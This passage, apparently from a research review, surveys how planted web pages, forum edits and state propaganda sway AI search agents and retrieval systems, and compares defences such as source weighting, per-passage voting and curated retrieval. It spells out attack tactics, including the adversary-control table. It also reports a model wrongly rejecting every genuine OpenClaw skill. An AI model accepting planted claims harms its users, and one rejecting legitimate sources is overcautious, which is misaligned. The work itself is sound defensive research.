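The first two rows compare hidden instructions with hidden false facts. Gemini 3 Flash followed 2.3% of the instructions but accepted 18.2% of the false facts, although both were in the same places on the same pages.

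### Authority

Chen and colleagues made a single page look authoritative by giving it invented credentials and presenting it as an institutional study or an expert's advice. The institutions did not exist, so a search for outside mentions of them would have found nothing. Eleven of the 13 models still recommended the brand at least some of the time.

The software around a model can greatly change how often forged authority succeeds. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly default settings. Forged authority succeeded 31.8 percentage points more often against Gemini 3 Flash, but 11.4 points less often against DeepSeek V4 Flash and 9.1 points less often against MiniMax M2.7. They did not find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible, so a builder who changes the surrounding software should test the model again.

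People also forge authority outside the laboratory. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed body that published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology built to get content cited by chatbots. None of the reports had a byline, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, found that an advertising firm had created the institute's site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

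None of these accounts measures whether the reports changed any chatbot's answers. The institute's pace is a clue that it is fake, since hardly any research group finishes 14 reports a day. But a model that retrieves one report would have to look at the rest of the site to notice the pace, and a publisher that released reports more slowly would not leave this clue.

### Agreement

To fabricate agreement, Chen and colleagues used three pages that looked like different kinds of sources, such as a review, a news story and a forum thread. Each recommended the brand without mentioning the other pages. When they varied the number of pages on Gemini 3 Flash, one page succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three succeeded 77%. The success rate barely changed when they showed the same institutional page two or three times, or when they moved the false pages down the list of results.

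The same author wrote all three pages, so by Goldman's test the second and third added no evidence. The model had no way to confirm this, but it could have accounted for the possibility.

The finding that copies had no effect seems to contradict the experiments on small open models, where identical tables had a strong effect. Several differences between the tests may explain this. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of a one-letter answer, which reflects even a slight influence, whereas Chen and colleagues counted only answers that recommended the brand. In the earlier test, a second copy also changed the balance from one table against one to two against one, while in SearchGEO the copies competed with about seven genuine results. Gemini 3 Flash could also search again and write a full answer, which the small models could not.

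Chen and colleagues tested copies only on Gemini 3 Flash, so other search agents may still be vulnerable to repeated copies. Resistance to copies offers users little protection anyway, because rewriting a page so that it no longer looks like a copy takes almost no effort.

### Citation

The most successful attack combined a forged page that looked authoritative, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. It worked in 66% of cases on consumer technology, 42% on law, 23% on health and 18% on finance. Because the forged page itself looked authoritative, the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed by themselves.

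A careful reader would give such a chain less weight than three unconnected pages, because the citations show that the review and the forum post depend on the first page. The ten models outside the Gemini family gave the chain more weight or treated the two cases alike. Two of the three Gemini models yielded more often to unconnected pages, though for one the difference was a single question. Chen and colleagues suggest that a prominent claim to authority sometimes prompts a model to check it, while simple agreement between pages gives the model nothing obvious to check.

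Counting recommendations also misses some of the damage, because in 15% of the citation-chain attacks that failed, the answer still moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted. The answering model cannot be relied on to notice either. Models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers about consumer technology at 0.61 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.30 from a separate model that did not know about the attack.

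### A trusted host

An attacker doesn't need to build a website to spread false claims if a popular one lets anyone post. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which run many searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

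Searches kept returning the same few pages however a question was worded. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Running many searches therefore gives less variety than it seems to, and someone who edits one popular page can reach people who ask quite different questions.

Zhang and colleagues intercepted the agents' search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented item, such as a restaurant, to the extract from one frequently retrieved page. The altered extract reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, 38% to 51% of the reports named the item, which is 22% to 37% of all runs. The researchers also added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. This text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread still named the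 item.

These rates count every report that names the item, even if it doesn't recommend it, so they are not directly comparable with SearchGEO's. They also vary by subject. When agents saw the altered text, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. A new local service is unremarkable, while many people are wary of new cryptocurrencies, and their warnings are in the training data.

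Filtering out strangely worded text does not help. The planted text was slightly more fluent than genuine forum posts, so a filter would discard the genuine posts first.

Blocking the sites stops the attack. With eight of these platforms blocked, Co-STORM used an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and did not search for replacements. Zhang and colleagues say this makes reports worse, but the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and is a poor measure of what first-hand accounts add. That is plausible for a question such as how to cancel a subscription when the company makes it hard, where other customers may be the only honest source. The experiment does not show how much worse the reports become.

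The three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by late 2026. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial systems, because that would have required posting false text on the live web, but they did count those systems' citations. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from these platforms and OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4%, so the two are probably not equally exposed.

After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements said people were already trying such attacks there. The researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through Co-STORM with altered search extracts, and 10% of the reports named a compound that does not exist.

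### The cost of suspicion

A model could resist all of these attacks by recommending nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in the main SearchGEO test, often flagging the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answering from the others. GPT-5.4-mini also resisted the attacks, but Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on its trained-in beliefs, since it averaged only 1.4 searches per question, compared with Claude's 2.3.

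A smaller test showed the weakness of both approaches. The researchers asked the two models to recommend "skills" for the OpenClaw assistant, which are add-ons for tasks such as booking flights or running a payroll. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here because the user may install whatever the model recommends.

| Ten questions about OpenClaw skills | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
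| Clean results: gave a useful answer | 0 | 10 |
| Clean results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 | 0 |
| Three false pages: recommended the invented skill | 0 | 10 |

On these questions, Claude rejected genuine and false pages alike, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted both. In the terms Basta and colleagues used for pressure from users, the models had opposite biases and no discrimination between good evidence and bad. GPT-5.4-mini may have done so much worse here than in the main test because its training had covered real password managers that it could recommend instead of an invented one, but few real skills.

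The test had only ten questions, so it can't show how often either fault occurs in general. Claude's false rejections seem to be specific to risky uses of OpenClaw. They disappeared in four versions of the questions where the skill would only read information, although Claude still gave no useful answer in three of the four. They also did not occur in 11 clean questions about another assistant and ordinary developer tools. GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptances were more general. It accepted 17 of 18 invented skills across three assistants, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16.

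Someone who wants to suppress a real product may be able to do so by flooding its market with obvious fakes, which may make a suspicious model distrust the whole category. Researchers who report an attack success rate of zero should therefore also report how often the model rejects genuine sources.

### What simulated attacks leave out

SearchGEO measures what happens once an attacker's page is among the search results. If the page appeared in only one search out of twenty, Gemini 3 Flash's rate would fall from 31.4% to about 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the agents retrieved the page the researchers had chosen, but not whether moderators would have deleted the added text or how long a search engine would have taken to detect it.

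Other simplifications make the attacks look weaker than they might be. Zhang and colleagues put their text at the end of the thread or extract, the least favourable place for it. Chen and colleagues did not adapt their pages to each model, as an attacker with time and money could. They also used GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models they tested, to write the false pages and judge the answers. This seems to have affected the results little, because another model's judgements matched on a sample of cases, and rewriting some of the pages with Claude changed at most one result.

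Germain's hot-dog page and the fake shops show that false pages reach the top of real search results, but not how often. Surveys of chatbots' answers on politically contested subjects come closer to an estimate, because governments have been trying to influence those answers for some time.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network exists partly to shape the answers of language models, a tactic that some researchers call LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions.

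Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this figure. They say that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and included in its count some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. In their own test, they repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly while casting doubt on it.

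Nearly all the references to Pravda came in response to questions so specific that no reputable outlet had covered the subject. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these voids explain the problem better than manipulation does. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who wants to manipulate answers will look for voids, or create them by inventing an event that no honest reporter could have covered. Germain's page worked in much the same way.

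For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, which tracks disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Both models repeated the contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Mistral presented it as true in 48% of those cases, or about a third of all its answers, and Claude in 28%, or about a fifth.

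The rates are much lower over a wider range of questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a test in which five models gave nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and news reports on Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions matched Kremlin narratives, and the share was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models gave the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

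Differences in the questions probably explain most of the gap between 70% and less than 10%. A general question about the war carries little risk, but a question about a village that only Russian media mention carries considerable risk. Averages over typical questions hide the higher risk, and tests made only of obscure questions exaggerate the risk most people face.

A forged institution also seems to be more effective than the Pravda sites. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

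The language of the question also affects which sources an assistant cites. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Only 1% of these citations led to the covert Pravda network, while most led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified these sources as belonging to the Russian state.

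These citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't explain them. They also didn't increase before the election, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say this suggests that the assistants' ordinary methods of choosing sources were mainly responsible. A large state news agency publishes a great deal in Russian and may rank well in a Russian search without any special effort to deceive a chatbot.

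### Which signs stay costly to fake

Academic formatting, invented credentials, several agreeing pages and citations among those pages now cost little more than the time of a language model.

The rewards can easily exceed that. Suppose 1,000 people ask Gemini 3 Flash a question, a fraudster's pages appear in the results each time, and each recommendation earns the fraudster $2 on average. At the rates in SearchGEO, going from one page to three adds about 380 recommendations, worth $760. Commenting on a popular thread also takes little work, though active moderators add to it by forcing the attacker to keep posting.

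Other signs of credibility depend on people the attacker does not control. Chen and colleagues assumed that their attacker could not take over government, university or other high-authority sites, so their success rates do not apply to a claim on a health ministry's website. An entry in an official register, years of dealings with real customers and a link from an organisation with nothing to gain are also hard to fake. Faking them is not impossible, but an attacker has to obtain each one separately, whereas producing a hundred agreeing pages is almost as easy as producing three.

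These costs deter a fraudster more than a government. The Russian state agency TASS has a long history, a large staff and a genuine domain, so it would pass all these checks and could still repeat a false claim.

GDI asked language models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russia had not, but its Defence Ministry said it had, and the state outlets TASS and Sputnik repeated the claim. The ministry had an obvious motive to announce a victory whether or not it had won one, and the two outlets added no evidence of their own. Mistral Large answered yes in some of its eight attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated the claim, but added that every report it had found came from state media quoting the ministry and that it could find no independent confirmation.

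## Methods for weighting sources and limiting damage

Claude detected that its reports about Volnoye shared an origin, but builders can't rely on a model to do this every time. Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to repeated text, though most of the methods below work in the software around the model. They estimate which sources are accurate, keep passages separate so that a bad one can't affect the others, score passages by credibility, or search only vetted material.

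### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Truth discovery methods estimate both how accurate sources are and how likely their claims are to be true, using each estimate to improve the other. TruthFinder, an algorithm that Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, starts by treating all websites as equally accurate. It then estimates how likely each claim is to be true, uses those estimates to revise the websites' accuracy scores, and repeats both steps until the scores settle.

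Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, ran such a loop at Google on 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. They defined a site's accuracy, *A*, as the probability that it gives the right value for a fact, such as a person's nationality, if it gives any value. Their basic model assumes that a site in error picks at random among *n* wrong values. Each site that gives a value therefore multiplies the odds of that value against any particular rival by

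*nA* / (1 − *A*).

With ten possible wrong values and an accuracy of 0.8, the paper's starting figure, this factor is 40. If three such sites give one nationality and two give another, the model assigns the first a probability of about 98%. It then resets each site's accuracy to the average probability of that site's claims and repeats the calculation.

A vote of three to two can justify 98% only if the sites are independent, as the model assumes. As with the three reports in the earlier calculation, even a small chance of a shared origin would lower the figure a lot. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that some sites copy others and that nobody had yet made copy detection work across billions of pages.

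"Knowledge-Based Trust" estimated the accuracy of 5.6 million websites. A manual check of 100 of the highest-scoring sites found 85 trustworthy, though only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 out of 1 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance. Popular gossip sites had high PageRank but low estimated accuracy. Twelve of the 100 sites had too few nontrivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, can earn a high score by stating that each film is in Hindi, and an adversary could build up a score in the same way.

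*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts the loop to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved documents. The method needs documents grouped by source and a set of questions for checking the sources against one another.

1. Give each of the *N* sources a weight of 1.
2. For each checking question, have the model answer from each source's documents alone, or reply "I don't know". Group the answers that mean the same thing, and choose the group with the greatest total weight.
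3. Set each source's reliability, *w*, to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. Change the source's weight to *Nw* − 1, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

A source that guesses among *N* possible answers matches about 1/*N* of the time, so its weight is zero. When a user asks a question, the system consults the most reliable sources first, stops once four of them have given relevant answers, and takes a weighted vote.

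Suppose five websites, A to E, list the years in which five bridges opened. A and B get every year right. C, D and E make various mistakes, and all three give 1954 for the Mill Bridge, which opened in 1945.

| Site | North | South | East | West | Mill | Starting weight | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1901 | 1912 | 1923 | 1934 | 1945 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1901 | 1912 | 1923 | 1934 | 1945 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
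| C | 1901 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1954 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1903 | 1912 | 1925 | 1931 | 1954 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1904 | 1915 | 1923 | 1937 | 1954 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, the correct year wins for four bridges, but for the fifth, 1954 beats the correct year, 1945, by three votes to two. A and B match four of the five winning answers, so their weight becomes 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. The others match two and keep a weight of 1. In round 2, 1945 wins by 6 to 3. A and B now match all five winning answers, while the others match one and their weight falls to 0.

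The loop corrected the error because C, D and E mostly disagreed with one another. Suppose instead that they belong to one owner, who copies A's correct years for the first four bridges and lies only about the Mill Bridge. In round 1, 1954 again wins by three to two. C, D and E match every winning answer and get a weight of 4, while A and B get 3. In round 2, 1954 wins by 12 to 6, and the weights stop changing, with the owner's three sites rated the most reliable.

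Checking sources against facts known from elsewhere improves truth discovery. When Dong and colleagues set the starting scores from an existing database of facts, one version of their model improved from 0.44 to 0.69 on a measure of how well it ranks true claims above false ones, where 1 is perfect. But this check would not expose the owner of C, D and E unless the known facts covered the Mill Bridge.

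Hwang and colleagues tested their method with nine sources, one to seven of which were wrong 90% of the time. Simple majority voting became much less accurate once more than four sources were unreliable, but the weighted vote lost little accuracy. These adversaries were wrong about nearly everything, which made them easier to identify than one that built a record of accuracy before lying. All the tests included unreliable sources, so they don't show whether the method reduces accuracy when every source is good.

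The method also gave reasonable estimates for two real politicians. Using Google News to check their claims, it estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims and 53.9% of the other's were true, compared with fact-checkers' figures of 16.5% and 60.6%. It was less accurate on individual posts from an X account that shares breaking news, because fewer outlets had covered the same events. Hwang and colleagues also warn that if someone hacks a reliable account, the account keeps its weight until the next update.

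### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages together, one bad passage can affect how it uses the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers from each passage separately, so a bad passage can corrupt only the answer based on it, and software then combines the answers.

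For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Suppose seven of ten passages support one answer and three support another. If an adversary replaces one of the seven, the vote becomes six to four and the result doesn't change. Replacing two produces a tie, and replacing three reverses the result. Each replacement takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the result is safe against *r* replacements if the lead is greater than 2*r*.

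On the web, an adversary is more likely to add a page than to replace one, and each added page pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top ten. To test whether an answer would survive *r* added pages, Xiang and colleagues leave out the *r* lowest-ranked passages and check whether the lead among the rest is greater than *r*. If the original vote is seven to three, one added page leaves at worst a six-to-three vote, which one new vote cannot overturn. Two added pages could leave a five-to-three vote, which two new votes could tie.

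The guarantee holds whatever the planted pages contain, even if the adversary knows the method, the model and the user's question. But it depends on an assumed maximum number of bad passages, and the system cannot observe the real number. It also protects whichever answer has the most support, even if that answer is a common mistake repeated in seven genuine passages.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer, discard the rare ones, and have the model answer again from the surviving keywords alone. At the default settings for short answers, if all ten passages produce answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers to survive, so an attacker would need two planted pages to get "Fuji" onto the list. For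 longer answers, RobustRAG can instead add up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word after reading each passage.

On questions about recent news, a small Mistral model answered 69% correctly with no defence and 71% with the keyword method. When the researchers planted one false passage among the ten, accuracy fell to 16% with no defence but was 72% with the keyword method. The researchers could prove for only 38% of the questions that no single planted passage could cause a wrong answer. They could not prove this for any question when five of the ten passages could be planted. The keyword method also lost detail in longer texts, lowering the average score for written biographies from 78 to 65 out of 100.

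Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, addressed this loss by using the separate answers only to choose which passages to keep.

1. The model answers from each passage alone, and software drops passages that produce "I don't know".
2. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. Software finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
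4. The model reads the chosen passages together and answers the question.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of which contained an instruction to give a false answer. News scores are percentages of correct answers, and a model graded the biographies out of 100.

| Defence | News, clean | News, attack at rank 1 | News, attack at rank 10 | Biographies, clean | Biographies, attack at rank 10 |
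|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 10 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean questions, but its guarantee requires stricter conditions than these results suggest. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, the system would keep exactly the honest passages as long as they were a majority. With a fallible checker, the proof requires low error rates and at most one bad passage in five. Even then, it shows only that the chance of keeping a bad passage shrinks as the number of passages grows. The SearchGEO attacks that planted three pages among about ten results would exceed the one-in-five limit.

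Those attacks also targeted recommendations, where voting works poorly because honest sources often disagree. Suppose that seven honest reviews of password managers split two, two, two and one among four products. Three planted pages recommending the same invented product would win the vote. If the contradiction checker treated different recommendations as contradictory, those three pages would also form the largest consistent set. Xiang and Shen and their colleagues ran their tests on factual questions and biographies, where honest pages mostly agree.

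For larger numbers of passages, Shen and colleagues have the model answer from 20 small random samples that favour high-ranked passages. Accuracy declined only gradually as they corrupted up to 20 of 50 passages, but these were the passages at the bottom of the ranking. At their settings, the bottom 20 together have less than 4% of the weight in each random draw, while the top three have about 27%. The method therefore relies heavily on the search engine to keep adversaries out of the top results, which Germain and the fake shops reached.

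Calling the model once per passage is also slow, and RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra calls by comparing the passages themselves. It forms many small groups of passages and represents each group as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. It then finds the tightest cluster containing more than half the groups, and gives the model an average of the passages in the group at the cluster's centre. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of one benchmark's questions correctly and gave the adversary's answer to 1%.

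Tan and colleagues' guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups contain no planted passages. Ten passages form 120 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 84 of them clean, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only how far the planted passages can move the chosen point, and a small move could still change a date or a dose.

### Scoring passages by credibility and uncertainty

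A credibility filter scores retrieved passages and removes or discounts the low-scoring ones. The score can come from the source's reputation or from the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG use the model's knowledge to spot false passages. But a model often searches because it has little knowledge of the subject, and Tan and colleagues point out that this method works poorly in that case.

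A filter can make an attack more effective. When Shen and colleagues tested AstuteRAG on news questions with a small Llama model, it answered 66% correctly on clean passages but 3% when the top-ranked passage contained a planted instruction. The same model with no defence answered 48% correctly under that attack. This may be because the model doing the filtering also read the planted instruction, a risk that separate screening is meant to avoid.

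Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, describe a system that keeps conflicting passages and measures how uncertain they leave the answer.

1. A small model reads each passage and scores how much evidence it gives for each candidate answer. Answers that differ only in wording count as one.
2. Software converts the scores into degrees of belief. With *M* candidate answers and total evidence *E* in the passage, evidence *e* for an answer becomes a belief of *e* / (*E* + *M*). The passage's uncertainty is *M* / (*E* + *M*).
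3. Software combines the passages one at a time, turning part of any conflict between them into uncertainty.
4. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that sources disagree, and from 0.65 it declines to give a definite answer.

When two passages are combined, their joint uncertainty is

*u*₁*u*₂ + 0.6*K*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their separate uncertainties. The conflict, *K*, is the sum of the products of their beliefs in different answers.

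Suppose an honest passage gives a museum's closing time as 5 p.m. and a planted one gives 8 p.m., each with an evidence score of 8. The system assigns each passage a belief of 0.8 in its answer and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the joint uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.384, or about 0.42, and the system tells the user that sources disagree. If the adversary adds a second passage that gives 8 p.m., the uncertainty falls to 0.22 and the system gives the false time as its answer.

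The order of the passages matters too. If the software combines the two planted passages first and the honest one last, the uncertainty is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. An adversary who knew the formula would therefore try to put a planted page last.

On standard questions from CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems, Hossain and colleagues' system gave exactly the right answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for a system without such safeguards. On questions with unreliable or contradictory passages, the share of responses with unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 68.4% to 34.8%. The system declined to give a definite answer to 39.2% of those questions, up from 5.2%, but it declined only 5.2% of questions that required combining several consistent passages. Hossain and colleagues did not test planted passages, and they acknowledge that their system treats all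 passages as equally reliable.

### Restricting retrieval to curated sources

Another option is to let the system search only a vetted collection and have it decline questions the collection does not cover. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of this approach in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They studied Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, as it prepared to reopen before an August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks.

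Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using about 670 of the service's expert-written articles and once using web search. Five students with a background in European affairs then reviewed most of the answers.

| Reviewers' judgement | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |
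| Was accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Was publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The flag rates are not directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated but could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Of the curated system's answers that failed to address the question, 87% acknowledged that the articles did not contain enough information.

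Much of the coverage was lost because the collection was old. Experts had written the articles between 2011 and 2013 and had not updated them, while many of the questions concerned the debate in 2026. A maintained collection would do better, though its editors would have to keep up with every subject users might ask about.

Suggesting good sources to the model is much weaker than restricting it to them. The prompt for web searches included a list of trusted domains. In a separate test, only 21% of citations went to those domains even with the list, and removing it reduced the share to 12%. Small technical differences also changed the mix of sources. The 287 web answers never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, Iceland's most widely used news source, but it was cited 50 times in each version of the separate test, which used nearly the same setup.

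Einarsson and colleagues did not attack either system. Outsiders could not write to the curated collection, so an adversary would have had to deceive or corrupt its editors, or break in. Blocking sites with user-generated content is a milder restriction. It stopped the forum attacks described earlier, but it leaves the rest of the web open. A service could also use its own articles first and search the web only when they fell short. In this study, it would have searched the web for about half the questions, and an adversary would target those.

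### What an adversary has to control

An adversary who knows how a method works will look for the easiest way to defeat it. The table covers an adversary who can publish web pages and get them retrieved.

| Method | What the adversary must control | Where this is easiest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from agreement | Sources with more than half the weight among those that answer the question | Obscure questions that few sources cover |
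| Separate answers and a vote | Enough passages to overcome the lead, such as three replacements in a seven-to-three vote | Questions on which honest passages split among several answers |
| Largest consistent set | A larger set of agreeing passages than the honest ones form, or an equally large set that ranks higher | The same questions |
| Filter that uses the model's knowledge | One plausible passage that the model cannot contradict | Events after training |
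| Combined uncertainty scores | One passage to create a disagreement; two against one honest passage to win in some orders | Questions with few honest passages |
| Curated collection | An editor, an editor's trusted source or a way to break in | Questions that the system passes on to the open web |

Only the curated collection requires the adversary to control something hard to produce. Most of the other methods count passages or websites, and one person can make as many of those as the method requires. Builders can strengthen a vote by counting pages that show signs of a shared origin as one vote, though an adversary can hide those signs.

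A system could also count only passages from publishers whose identity it has authenticated and who have a record outside the web, such as regulators, hospitals and established newspapers. An adversary would then need to deceive or take over three such organisations to reverse a seven-to-three vote. But the system would lose much of the coverage that makes web search useful, and for many obscure questions it would have no passages to count.

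## Deciding what to tell the user

Any method of weighing passages gives a system, at best, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. That estimate alone doesn't determine what the system should tell the user. A model might be 83% sure that a mushroom grows under birch trees and 83% sure that it is safe to eat. It could reasonably mention the birch trees, but it should not say that the mushroom is safe.

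Having a model trust sources less whenever the subject is dangerous is a shortcut that works badly, because a lower probability is not always safer. Suppose a weak source reports that two common medicines interact, and the evidence makes this 20% likely. A model that lowered that estimate further because the subject is medical might leave the report out, though most patients would want to hear about a one-in-five chance of harm. The model should keep the 20% estimate and then decide what to tell the user.

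### The threshold for asserting

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost to the user of hearing it if it is false, and *W* the cost of not hearing it if it is true. Stating a truth and keeping quiet about a falsehood cost nothing. Asserting the claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and withholding it has an expected cost of *pW*. Asserting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pW*, which rearranges to

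*p* > *F* / (*F* + *W*).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. The law professor John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in 1968, and the main legal standards of proof fit it fairly well.

| *F* compared with *W* | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from even odds | Nearest legal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | More than 1 | Preponderance of the evidence, for most civil claims |
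| 3 times | 0.75 | More than 3 | Clear and convincing evidence, for example to commit someone to a mental hospital |
| 10 times | 0.91 | More than 10 | Beyond reasonable doubt, for criminal convictions |
| 99 times | 0.99 | More than 99 | None |

Courts avoid putting numbers on the two higher standards. When C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges in 1982, their answers averaged about 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 90% for reasonable doubt. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a similar threshold for reasonable doubt. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

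For the report about the medicines, a false warning leads to an unnecessary phone call to a pharmacist, while failing to mention a real interaction could put someone in hospital. If *W* is nine times *F*, the threshold is only 0.1. The model still should not say flatly that the medicines interact, since it rates an interaction as unlikely. It can mention the unconfirmed report and suggest asking a pharmacist.

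When the evidence is insufficient, a model can make a weaker claim or look for more evidence, whereas a court has to decide for one side and uses the burden of proof to determine which side loses.

### Whether stakes change what may be asserted

In an example the philosopher Keith DeRose published in 1992, a couple drive past their bank on a Friday, see long queues and consider coming back the next day. The husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If nothing depends on the deposit, it seems fine for him to say he knows the bank will be open. If an important cheque will bounce unless they pay the money in by Monday, he should admit that he doesn't know and go in to check, even though his evidence is the same.

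DeRose concluded that the standard for using the word "know" varies with the speaker's context. Jason Stanley went further in 2005 and argued that the stakes affect whether the husband knows at all. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. If Stanley and Williamson are both right, higher stakes can make an assertion improper even when the evidence is the same.

Critics reply that knowledge depends on evidence and truth, and that the anxious husband may well know the bank will be open but would still be foolish not to check. Experiments give them some support. David Rose and colleagues reported in 2019 that raising the stakes hardly affected whether people in many countries said that someone in such a story knew. A builder doesn't have to take a side, because both sides agree that the husband should check.

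Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong, since they need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to whoever will use the result. Jeffrey's approach is attractive for a model because users seldom tell it what they plan to do. But many users want a direct answer, such as a phone number, and developers generally don't want models to state probabilities. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should express uncertainty in ordinary words by default and give percentages only on request.

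A high probability may also not be enough to justify an assertion. Someone with one of the thousand tickets in a lottery has a 99.9% chance of losing, yet it seems wrong to tell them they have lost before the result is announced. A model can avoid this by saying "almost certainly". The problem is more serious when the probability comes only from an average. If 99.5% of the phone numbers in an online directory are correct, each number seems to pass a threshold of 0.99. But fraudsters choose which numbers to falsify, so the share of correct numbers could be far lower for the companies they like to impersonate.

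### Whether attribution is enough

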